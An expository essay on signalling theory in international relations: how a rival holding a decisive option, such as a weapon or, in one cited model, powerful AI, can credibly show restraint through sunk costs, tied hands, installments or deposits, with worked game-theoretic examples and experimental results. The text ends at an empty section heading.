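# When Unilateral Restraint Is Believed: Signals of Cooperation from Parties That Hold a Decisive Option

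## What a restraint signal is and why a decisive option matters

A restraint signal is an act or promise by which one rival gives something up to show that it will not exploit the other. States send such signals when they cut their forces, stop testing a weapon or promise not to strike first. Political scientists call this reassurance, and they disagree about how well it works. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe two camps. Offensive realists hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst. Their critics answer that a well-chosen signal lets two peaceful states recognise each other. Reassurance is harder when the party showing restraint keeps a capability that could win the contest outright.

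Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have 1,000 tanks. A also has a weapon that could knock out B's government and armed forces within an hour, before B could retaliate. A scraps 400 tanks in front of B's cameras and says it wants peace, but keeps the weapon. What has B learned?

By scrapping 400 tanks, A has shown B that it will accept a real loss, since the tanks cost money and A's other neighbours may now grow bolder. But B can't tell from this whether A would attack, because an A that planned to attack would use the weapon and hardly miss the tanks.

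### What the receiver can infer

In game theory terms, A is the sender and B is the receiver. A's type is what B cannot observe about A. Two types are enough here: a restrained type, which would not exploit B if it had the chance, and an aggressive type, which would. Prior trust, t, is the probability B assigns, before any signal, to A being restrained.

B should revise that probability by Bayes' rule. Say t is 0.4, and B thinks a restrained A would scrap the tanks with probability 0.9 and an aggressive A with probability 0.3. The chance that A is restrained and scraps them is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that A is aggressive and scraps them is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Once the tanks are gone, B's trust should be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67. If an aggressive A were just as likely as a restrained one to scrap them, B's trust would stay at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4. How far B's trust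 moves from 0.4 depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, and the size of the sacrifice does not enter the calculation.

Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its own conduct alone. In a separating equilibrium, the two types act differently, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they act alike and the receiver learns nothing about type. In mixed cases between these two, the aggressive type copies the restrained one some of the time. Yoder and Haynes draw a further distinction that matters for experiments. A signal is objectively credible if restrained types are more likely than aggressive types to send it, and subjectively credible to the extent that real people change their minds when they see it.

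Words alone usually don't reveal whether a party intends to hold back. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) explains that every type of leader wants the other side to hold back, whatever that leader plans to do, so every type has reason to send the same reassuring message. The paper also finds an exception. In its model, fairly tough leaders care most about knowing what the opponent will do, and they say "Hawk" to find out. The leaders who still say "Dove" are then the peaceable ones and a few very tough impostors, and the peaceable ones can trust each other despite the risk. This requires the gain from attacking an unguarded opponent to be small, so that very tough leaders are rare, but a weapon that can win a conflict in one strike makes that gain large.

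So a signal normally has to involve some sacrifice. It is informative only if sending it would be a greater net loss for the aggressive type than for the restrained type, counting both what each gives up and what each gains from being believed.

*National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev 2014), illustrates the rule with numbers for the reverse problem, in which a tough state wants a rival to believe it will fight. Leaving things alone is worth 0 to the state, and making the rival give way is worth 10. If escalating lowers a tough state's payoff by 5 and a weak state's by 11, the weak state would end at −1 even if its bluff worked. It therefore never escalates, and a rival that sees escalation can be certain the state is tough. If escalating lowers the weak state's payoff by only 7, a successful bluff leaves it with 3, so it sometimes bluffs. With a prior probability of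 0.4 that the state is tough, a weak state escalates one time in six, and a rival that sees escalation should put the probability that the state is tough at 0.8.

The same arithmetic applies to the tanks. If B's trust is worth 10 to either type of A, and either type loses 5 by scrapping the tanks, both will scrap them, so B learns nothing about which type it faces, even though the loss is real. An aggressive A that has kept its weapon may value B's trust even more than a restrained A does, because it can exploit a rival that has dropped its guard.

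Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that sending a credible signal would hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. One of Slantchev's examples is a car warranty. The maker of a sound car can promise ten years of repairs and expect to make few, while the maker of a bad car would have to pay for many.

### Two kinds of costly signal, and then four

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes between sinking costs and tying hands, and most later work starts from this distinction. Leaders sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because voters who heard the pledge would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although that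 carries the greater risk of war.

Fearon's leaders were mainly trying to look resolute, and his two signals, tying hands and sinking costs, do not work equally well for leaders who want to look harmless. Tying hands ought to be ideal for a restrained sender, which will keep its promise and so never face the penalty for breaking it. But Yoder points out that the usual enforcement by the public is missing. Publics tend to punish leaders more for concessions than for shows of strength, and in experiments the penalty for breaking an assurance has been weaker than the penalty for abandoning a threat, or absent. Most military restraint therefore sinks costs as well, because a state that cuts its forces is more exposed to everyone. Some restrained states will not accept that exposure and will send only small signals, which an aggressive state can easily copy.

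Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two differences gives four types of signal. Quek tested each type on American adults, 1,707 in total, who read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. Quek set the cost of the signal at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

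| Form | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example | Mean rating at cost 0, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base year after year | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters will enforce | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
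| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some or all by keeping its word | Evacuating civilians from a disputed border | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Reducible costs made a threat more believable than a free one even when they were small, but small sunk costs, tied hands and installments did not. For installments, even the difference between a free and an expensive signal could have been due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, and notes that a sender may also stop paying them. The respondents judged threats by an unnamed country, so the ratings apply to promises of restraint only by analogy.

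The four forms are easy to apply to restraint. A could scrap tanks (sunk), pay every year for a foreign inspection post on its soil (installment), sign a treaty under which its trading partners would impose sanctions if it attacked (tied hands), or lodge a large deposit with a neutral bank and get it back after ten years of peace (reducible).

Real acts seldom fit a single category of signal. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) argues that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, since the state must pay for it whatever happens and it improves the odds of winning. Altman and Quek's *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviews the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream literature and finds almost no clear-cut ones. States generally prefer to spend the money on something useful in a war. Similar suspicion is reasonable about cuts, since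 a state may scrap what it was going to retire anyway.

### Which game are the two sides playing?

Whether B should respond to A's signal depends on what each side would gain by exploiting the other. The two games below illustrate how these gains can differ. Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs, with A's listed first. Cooperating means holding back, and defecting means arming, attacking or otherwise taking advantage.

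**Stag hunt (both restrained)**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

**Prisoner's dilemma (both aggressive)**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other side will. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. When a restrained player faces an aggressive one, the restrained player has the stag hunt's payoffs and the aggressive player has the prisoner's dilemma's. The restrained player cannot tell from its own payoffs which kind of opponent it faces.

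If a restrained B expects a restrained A to cooperate and an aggressive A to defect, cooperating gives B 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, or 3t − 1 on average. Defecting gives it t on average, so B should cooperate if t is above one half. In the earlier example, B started at 0.4 and would have defected, but a signal that raised its trust to 0.67 would have led it to cooperate. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) builds a theory of reassurance on trustworthy players being more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation.

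Motive is only one source of the uncertainty. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, follow Robert Jervis in letting military technology determine which game states play. Even states that want only security face a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage, and a stag hunt if defence does. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate reading of which game it is in. A state whose reading is just on the safe side defects, because its rival may have a worse reading. A state with a somewhat better reading has to allow for that defection, so it defects too, and the same reasoning spreads to states with still better readings. Under the paper's assumptions, which make defection a fairly safe choice, nobody cooperates in any equilibrium, and talking beforehand often fails to help. The result depends on those assumptions, but it suggests that B needs to know more than whether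 A is well-meaning, because a weapon that rewards striking first can make even a well-meaning state dangerous.

### Decisive, unrestricted, and three separate questions

An option is decisive if using it would settle the contest before the victim could punish the user. This matters first because it makes misplaced trust more harmful. If B's loss from being exploited in the stag hunt grows from −1 to −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating brings B 12t − 10 on average, and B needs trust above 10/11, about 0.91, to cooperate, where one half was enough before. To raise its trust that far from 0.4, B would have to see an act that a restrained A was more than fifteen times as likely to perform as an aggressive A, compared with three times for the tank-scrapping in the first calculation.

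A decisive option also weakens the penalties for breaking a promise. If the victim was the one who would have imposed them, there may be nobody left to do so, and the promise then constrains A only if A's own public or a third party can still punish A.

The calculation assumes that B can act on its doubts to protect itself, such as by dispersing its forces, building a weapon of its own or attacking first. Yoder treats this as a necessary condition for reassurance. If B could not make itself safer in a way that left A worse off, A would have no reason to care what B believed.

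An option is unrestricted if no rule, physical limit or other party can stop its holder from using it. This is separate from whether the option is decisive. An army that a president can send across the border at will is unrestricted, but it is not decisive if the victim can hit back. A weapon that wins in an hour but fires only when a neutral state turns a second key is decisive but restricted. A's weapon in the example is both decisive and unrestricted, so B's safety depends entirely on A's choice.

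B then has three things to find out, and evidence on one may be worthless for the others. The first is what A wants now, which a signal that separates the types reveals. The second is what A will want later. A state may behave well because stronger rivals constrain it, and its conduct under constraint is a poor guide to what it will do once free. Yoder gives the example of American observers in the early 2000s, who could see that China was cooperating with the existing order but knew that even a hostile China would have had good reason to do so while it was still rising. The third is whether the people who negotiate for A control the weapon at all. If a general can fire it without the president's consent, B needs evidence about the general, which the president's tanks don't provide.

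## How a risky first step can reveal a trustworthy rival

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side in the Cold War to start lowering tension without waiting for a treaty. He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

A state that follows GRIT first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then names a small conciliatory act, carries it out and invites its rival to reciprocate. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a somewhat riskier step. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates. Osgood wanted the state to vary the types of steps it took, and did not ask it to give up its ability to strike back with nuclear weapons.

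Psychologists later tested the idea in the laboratory. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each played against one of four programmed strategies, presented as the choices of a single person. The GRIT strategy combined a general statement of intent, announcements of specific choices and some retaliation against exploitation. A competitive strategy also made announcements but used them to deceive. Tit-for-tat copied the player's last move and sent no messages, and a control strategy cooperated half the time.

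Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with the other three strategies. In the last ten rounds, all four strategies cooperated every time without announcing it, and towards the end of those rounds GRIT no longer drew more cooperation than the others.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. On average, only 16 groups and individuals faced each strategy. GRIT also differed from tit-for-tat in more than one way, so we can't tell whether the announcements or the pattern of moves made the difference. And the players had little to fear, since anyone whose cooperation went unreturned lost one round out of 30 and could retaliate in the next. The experiment suggests that announced and consistent steps can draw cooperation from people who would gain by exploiting them. We can learn much less from it about whether people can use such steps to work out what a dangerous rival wants.

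### Kydd's two-round model

An aggressive state can also announce small concessions and carry them out. So a rival needs to know how large a concession must be to count as evidence of trustworthiness, and a restrained state needs to know whether it can make one that large without too much risk. Kydd answers both questions with a game-theoretic model.

Suppose two states that share a long border play a game with two rounds. In the first, each decides whether to pull its troops back from one district. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust in the other, and decides whether to pull back from the whole border. In both rounds, the states choose at the same time.

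The second-round payoffs are the same as in the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma above. A restrained player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, and an aggressive player gets the reverse. The first-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by α. If α is 0.2, the district matters a fifth as much as the whole border.

Suppose restrained players cooperate in the first round and aggressive players defect. If both players cooperate, each knows the other is restrained, and they cooperate again. Otherwise, both defect in the second round and get 0. This is a separating equilibrium only if neither type can gain by acting like the other.

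**The aggressive player.** If its rival is restrained, it gets 2α in the first round by defecting and α by cooperating. If its rival is aggressive, it gets 0 by defecting and −α by cooperating. Either way, imitating a restrained player costs it α. What it gains is a chance to exploit a restrained rival in the second round, which is worth 2 instead of 0. It meets a restrained rival with probability t, so the expected gain is 2t. It will refuse to imitate when the cost is at least as large as the gain:

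α ≥ 2t

**The restrained player.** If its rival is restrained, it gets 2α in the first round by cooperating and α by defecting. Cooperating also leads to mutual cooperation in the second round, worth 2 instead of 0, so the total gain is α + 2. If its rival is aggressive, cooperating brings −α instead of 0 and nothing afterwards. It will therefore accept the risk when

t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α

Collecting the terms in α gives α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. When t is below one half, 1 − 2t is positive, and dividing by it gives

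α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

At t = 1/3, the lower limit is 2/3 and the upper limit is (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, so a first step separates the types if it is worth between 2/3 and 2 times the main stake.

The table gives each type's expected total over both rounds at t = 1/3, if the rival takes cooperation in the first round as proof of restraint.

| First-round stakes (α) | Restrained, cooperates | Restrained, defects | Aggressive, cooperates | Aggressive, defects |
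|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When α is 0.2, both types do better by cooperating. The aggressive player gives up only 0.2 for a one-in-three chance of gaining 2. A sensible rival will expect this, so it can't treat cooperation as proof of restraint. According to Yoder and Haynes, if trust is low, aggressive players sometimes imitate restrained ones, and restrained players respond by sometimes cooperating in the second round. If trust is one half or more, everyone cooperates in the first round, so no one learns the other's type. Restrained players then cooperate in the second round because of their prior trust, and aggressive players exploit them at full stakes.

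When α is 3, both types do better by defecting. A restrained player who cooperates has a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 and a two-in-three chance of losing 3, so cooperating loses on average. A step of this size would be excellent evidence of restraint if anyone took it. Since nobody does, two restrained players end up in the same conflict as two aggressive ones.

Only at the middle value does each type prefer to act differently.

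### Why there is always a right size

For any t between 0 and one half, 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t, so some step always separates the types. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the rival defects. But if the rival also cooperates, a restrained player is glad to have cooperated, while an aggressive player would rather have exploited the rival. The restrained player is therefore always willing to take a somewhat larger risk than the aggressive one. Kydd concluded from this in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which Yoder and Haynes quote, that restrained states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

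The range of suitable steps widens and moves upward as trust rises. It runs from 0.10 to about 0.11 at t = 0.05, from 0.4 to about 0.67 at t = 0.2, and from 0.8 to 4 at t = 0.4. More suspicious rivals need a smaller step because an aggressive player who expects to meet mostly other aggressive players sees little chance of finding a victim, so even a small loss deters it from imitating a restrained player. At t = 0.5 and above, a restrained player will take a step of any size, but aggressive players stop copying the step only if it is worth at least as much as the main stake.

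In these conditions, t is the sender's trust in its rival, because that trust determines what the sender expects to gain or lose. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd's main results still hold when the two sides trust each other unequally, but the sides may need to take steps of different sizes. For example, if A's trust in B is 0.4 and B's trust in A is 0.2, A needs a step between 0.8 and 4, while B needs one between 0.4 and 0.67.

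In another equilibrium, everybody defects in both rounds, whatever the values of t and α, because neither side has any reason to cooperate if it is sure that the other will defect. Kydd leaves this outcome aside because he thinks it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough to cooperate would settle for something worse for both. That is reasonable, but it means the model shows how restrained rivals can find each other without proving that they will.

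The result also depends on how much an aggressive player could gain by exploiting a restrained rival in the second round. That gain is the 2 in the condition α ≥ 2t, and a larger gain would require a larger first step.

### Are informative steps too dangerous to take?

Several scholars doubt that a state can find a step of the right size in practice. They think a step large enough to show whether its rival is trustworthy is usually too risky to take.

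Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that reassurance is no easier in the circumstances usually thought best for it, when defensive weapons differ clearly from offensive ones and work better. Aggressive states will then buy defensive weapons too, so restrained states can't identify themselves by buying them, as many scholars had expected. A restrained state would have to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery finds that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

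Yoder makes a similar point about defensive weapons. When they are the efficient choice, all but the most aggressive states will rely on them, so a rival that sees a state buying them learns only that the state is not among the most aggressive. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement is good evidence of a state's restraint only if it favours the rival, because an aggressive state would also sign one that improved its own relative position.

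Rosato (2014) goes further, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato's 2015 policy brief for International Security, explains why arms cuts do not solve the problem. Great powers rarely make significant cuts, because cuts may leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. They can't easily switch to defensive weapons either, because their various missions require a mixture of offensive and defensive weapons, and governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not tell the two apart. Rosato also argues that knowing a rival's present intentions would not be enough, since new leaders may come to power or the same leaders may change their minds.

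*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a response to Rosato in the same journal. Kydd's model contains an answer to the claim that informative steps are too dangerous to take. A state that finds one step too dangerous can take a smaller one, which is enough when trust is low. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state could not assume the worst after seeing such a step, because it would be ignoring evidence. They also note that the bleak result of Acharya and Ramsay, described above, does not count against Kydd, because the players in that model can only talk and have no risky step to take.

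The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kydd shows that a suitable step exists if the players can choose any value of α. Montgomery is concerned with the steps that military policy offers, which may come only in certain sizes. A state can withdraw one division or two, but it can't easily make the withdrawal worth between 10 and 11% of the main stake, as the model requires at t = 0.05. It would also have to know how its rival values the withdrawal. So Kydd's reply is convincing where trust is moderate and the range of suitable steps is wide. Where trust is very low, the range still exists in the model, but a state could easily miss it.

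The model answers Rosato's point about the future less well, because it assumes that each player keeps the same type in both rounds, so learning what a rival wants now is the same as learning what it will want later. Rosato's point that great powers rarely cut their forces is harder to interpret. It may mean that such cuts are too dangerous, or that few leaders have tried them, in which case the record doesn't show how rivals would respond. Kydd and Montgomery both draw on Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War in arguing about how reassurance works. The disagreement continues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026), which concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

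### Testing the model with real players

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, they paired subjects at random and gave each subject a type. Subjects knew their own type but knew only the probability that their partner was restrained, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

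The experiment used Kydd's payoffs, converted into money so that no subject could end up owing anything. In the second round, a restrained subject earned $1 from mutual cooperation, 67 cents from exploiting the partner, 33 cents from mutual defection and nothing from cooperating alone. An aggressive subject earned $1 from exploiting the partner and 67 cents from mutual cooperation. First-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, subjects saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

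Three levels of trust and six levels of stakes make 18 combinations. According to the model, restrained players should cooperate in the first round in 17 of them, and pairs of restrained players should always cooperate in the second round in 14. Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose these favourable conditions because failure even there would count heavily against the theory.

The players' choices broadly followed Kydd's logic. Aggressive players cooperated far less in the first round when α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while restrained players cooperated at about the same rate until α passed 0.6. As a result, cooperation became better evidence of restraint as the stakes grew. Restrained players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Subjects' trust accordingly rose more after a cooperative move at higher stakes.

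These percentages convert to the ratios used in the previous section. If the three trust levels came up equally often, about half of all players were restrained. A share of 85% then means that restrained players were between five and six times as likely as aggressive ones to cooperate at the highest stakes. At the lowest stakes, they were less than one and a half times as likely. Cooperation at the highest stakes would raise a receiver's trust from 0.4 to about 0.79. That is above the threshold of one half in the ordinary stag hunt, but below the 0.91 that B needed when it stood to lose 10 from being exploited.

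Pairs of restrained players also did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory implies, but they cooperated far less often than it predicts. Across all trust levels, cooperation peaked at α = 0.6, where just over 40% of restrained pairs cooperated in the second round. With high trust, the peak was 54%. With low trust, 60 to 80% of restrained pairs still ended in conflict at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts full separation at 0.8 and 1.

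Part of the reason is that both players have to cooperate, and if each independently does so two thirds of the time, both will do so in only 44% of games. But many players were also more cautious than they should have been. Yoder and Haynes found that restrained players defected 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating in the first round was the better choice for them, given how other subjects were actually behaving. With high trust and α at 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round brought an expected 91 cents and defecting 65 cents.

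Dislike of risk may explain some of these defections, but the defectors were also worse at judging their partners. Yoder and Haynes compared restrained players who had cooperated with those who had defected even though cooperation was the better choice. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by 0.254 on average and the defectors by 0.189. The cooperators guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time and the defectors 65%. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do, but may describe how some people think.

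The results at low trust count against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust doesn't matter, but they are less damaging to the reasoning behind it. When trust is low, a narrower range of steps separates trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones, so players who make mistakes are more likely to choose a step outside that range.

Undergraduates playing for a dollar can show whether people follow the reasoning when the rules are clear. Yoder and Haynes argue that their subjects, many of them economics majors, could readily understand the incentives. They expect experienced policymakers to be more rational, if anything, so the pattern across different stakes should hold for them too, and the shortfall in cooperation might be smaller. Previous research found that students and military officers made different choices and handled uncertainty differently, which gives some reason for caution.

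The size of the payments is a more serious limit. A subject who cooperated alone in the second round earned 33 cents less than if both players had defected, and could go on to the next game however badly this one went. Leaders who could lose a war might be far more cautious, and the experiment doesn't show how much more. The subjects also knew the exact probability that their partner was restrained, saw every move without error and had to consider only two types, whereas real rivals have to guess at all of this. The direction of the results is therefore more useful than the percentages. Riskier steps will probably be more informative, and very risky ones will probably be rare, but the figures of 40 and 54% are not estimates of how often restrained states would succeed.

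## Why sacrifices lose their meaning when the decisive option is kept

In Kydd's two-round game, an aggressive player who fools a restrained rival gets a payoff of 2 in the second round. If the aggressive player holds a decisive option, that payoff could be much larger. Replacing the 2 with a larger number extends the arithmetic to that case.

Let the second-round prize for exploiting a restrained rival rise from 2 to V, and leave every other payoff alone. Imitation still costs an aggressive player α, but its expected gain rises from 2t to tV. It refuses to imitate only if

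α ≥ tV

The most that a restrained player will risk is still 2t/(1 − 2t). In a separating equilibrium it never trusts an aggressive rival in the second round, so the larger prize never comes at its expense. A step that separates the types therefore exists only if tV is no larger than 2t/(1 − 2t), which simplifies to

V ≤ 2 / (1 − 2t)

At t = 1/3, the right-hand side is 6. If V is 10, an aggressive player will copy any step worth less than 3.33 times the main stake, while a restrained player will take no step worth more than twice the main stake. So any step a restrained player is willing to take is too small to deter an aggressive one.

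The limit on V is about 2.2 at t = 0.05, 3.3 at t = 0.2 and 10 at t = 0.4. So the claim that restrained states can always find a suitable step, however little they trust each other, is fragile. It fails when trust is very low and the prize is just over a tenth larger than the original.

When trust is one half or more, a restrained player will take a step of any size, so a large enough step always separates the types in the model. But at t = 0.6 and V = 100, that step would have to be worth at least 60 times the ordinary second-round stake, which is very large for a first step. Yoder and Haynes used the original payoffs in their experiment, so it doesn't show how people behave when the prize is this large.

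### A rival that can attack first

Players in this game can protect themselves only by refusing to cooperate. A state that fears a decisive weapon can take the more drastic step of launching a preventive attack, attacking now because it fears the other side will be more powerful later.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put that choice into a signalling model. Their model is about the United States, whose rivals might fear that powerful AI would let it threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will make such dominance possible, but argue that fear of it alone could start a war. The mathematics doesn't depend on AI, so A and B can again stand for the two sides.

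The game has four steps:

1. Chance decides whether A is restrained or aggressive. A knows the answer, and B knows only the probability t that A is restrained.
2. A chooses a signal with a cost of m, which may be zero.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game.
4. If B has waited, A acquires the decisive option and either uses it or holds back.

The payoffs below are illustrative and exclude the cost of any signal. Each side loses 10 in a war, dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive A, and B loses 100 if A dominates it.

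| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B waits and A uses the option | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost of war is c, A's prize is V, and B's loss is L, which is larger than c. If A is restrained, it gains nothing from using the option, and the model assumes it holds back.

If A sends no signal, B expects to lose 100 × (1 − t) by waiting and 10 by attacking, so B will attack if its trust, t, is below 0.9. Both types of A want to prevent that, so both have a reason to look restrained.

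In the model, B can attack before the decisive option exists. The model therefore fits a sender that is still building its weapon better than it fits the A that scrapped its tanks, which already has one. If the weapon already works, B has to expect A to answer an attack with it. B may then have no good way to protect itself, and by Yoder's condition A would have little reason to reassure B.

### Why sunk costs reveal nothing

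Suppose a sunk cost m did separate the types. A restrained A would incur it, an aggressive A would not, and B would attack only an A that had not incurred it. Neither type could then do better by acting like the other.

The aggressive type gets −10 if it doesn't pay, because B attacks. If it pays, B waits, and it can use the option to get 100 − m. It will decline to pay only if 100 − m is no better than −10, so m must be at least 110.

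The **restrained type** gets −m if it makes the sacrifice. If it doesn't, B attacks and it gets −10, so it will make the sacrifice only if m is no more than 10.

To separate the types, a sunk cost would have to be at least 110 and at most 10, which is impossible. In general, the lower limit is V + c and the upper limit is c. The gap between them is V, the value of dominance, so the proof doesn't need a huge prize. If dominance were worth only 1, the limits would be 11 and 10, and separation would still fail. Raising c, the cost of war, doesn't help either. If war cost 1,000, an aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 1,100 to avoid it, and a restrained A would accept up to 1,000.

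In this model, a sunk cost is not even weak evidence that A is restrained. Persuading B to wait is worth 110 to an aggressive A and 10 to a restrained A. If paying made B more likely to wait, it would do so equally for both types, so any payment worthwhile for a restrained A would also be worthwhile for an aggressive A. B therefore has no reason to trust A more after seeing it pay.

Patell and Guest do see one indirect use for sunk costs. A government that has spent heavily to show restraint may face more anger at home if it later breaks its promise, because voters will also resent the waste. The sacrifice then adds to the penalty for breaking the promise, even though it is not by itself evidence of what the government wants.

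### Installments, penalties and deposits

The table compares sunk costs with the other three forms of costly signal by showing what an aggressive A gets after sending each one.

| Form of signal | B attacks | B waits, A uses the option | B waits, A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −10 − m | 100 − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −10 | 100 − m | −m |
| Tied hands | −10 | 100 − m | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −10 − m | 100 − m | 0 |

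For sunk and installment costs, using the option is worth 100 more than holding back, whatever the value of m. For tied hands and reducible costs, the difference is 100 − m, so a large enough m removes the temptation to use the option.

Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, with the same limits of 110 and 10, and may do worse in practice. Quek distinguishes installments that a sender cannot escape, such as those for something it can't soon dismantle, from installments that it could stop paying, which may need a separate penalty to back them up. If A won the contest outright, few others could make it keep paying. An aggressive A would then expect to pay less than a restrained one, and would find the signal even easier to copy.

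With tied hands, A incurs the penalty only if it uses the option. Suppose the prize is 100 and the penalty is 60. An aggressive A can accept the penalty, wait for the option, use it and still gain 40. But if the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by using the option, so it holds back. B can then wait safely, although it has learned nothing about which type it faces. Patell and Guest prove that an equilibrium in which both types accept the penalty and neither uses the option exists only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize.

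Raising the penalty further doesn't make the types act differently from each other. An aggressive A that refused the penalty would provoke an attack and get −10. If it accepts, it can always keep its word and get 0, so it will accept a penalty of any size.

Threats work differently from promises of restraint. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a defender that wants to show it will fight. In that model, a penalty for backing down can separate resolute from irresolute defenders, or it can commit an irresolute defender to fight. Separation is possible because an irresolute defender that accepted the penalty would later have to fight or suffer it, and so may prefer not to send the signal. An aggressive state that keeps a promise of restraint gives up only a prize it doesn't yet have, and it avoids a war. A penalty for breaking the promise can therefore normally commit an aggressive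 state to restraint, but it can't reveal that the state is aggressive.

If A offers to tie its hands, B should therefore ask whether the penalty is larger than anything A could gain, and whether anyone could impose it after A had won. The offer alone doesn't show goodwill, because an aggressive A would make it too. Patell and Guest think that A would lose something by ruining its reputation, since it might do better by outgrowing its rivals than by ruling over them, but they doubt that this loss would be enough on its own.

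A reducible cost works similarly. Suppose A lodges a deposit that is returned if A holds back. A deposit of at least 100 makes both types hold back, so it again doesn't show which type A is. The deposit is riskier for A than a penalty, because A loses it if B attacks anyway. With a deposit of 100, A would then end at −110.

The advantage of a deposit is that nobody has to be willing to punish A afterwards, provided that A can't seize the money back. For that reason, Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals. Their main doubt is whether the deposit would be large enough, since a sum that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.

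### When the types do separate

Patell and Guest find one special case in which tied hands or a deposit would separate the types. They suppose that an aggressive A fears leaving its option unused, because B might develop one of its own and erase A's lead. The aggressive A therefore expects a loss, r, from holding back. A restrained A doesn't share this fear.

The types then separate if r is at least c and m is at least V + c. Suppose r is 15 and the penalty m is 120. An aggressive A gets −10 if it refuses the penalty, because B attacks. It gets −15 if it accepts and holds back, and −20 if it accepts and uses the option, so it refuses. A restrained A gets 0 if it accepts and −10 if it refuses, so it accepts, and B can tell the two types apart.

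If r were only 5, an aggressive A would rather hold back than fight. It would accept the penalty, and a penalty of 105 or more would keep it from using the option. The same fear doesn't make sunk or installment costs credible signals, because an aggressive A is still free to use the option once it has it, and so never faces the danger of leaving it unused.

This kind of separation tells B which type it faces but is hardly reassuring. The aggressive type reveals itself by preferring a war now to a peace in which it might lose its lead, and B then has to fight that war. When both types accept a sufficient penalty, B learns less about which type it faces, but there is no war.

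### What peace is worth to each type

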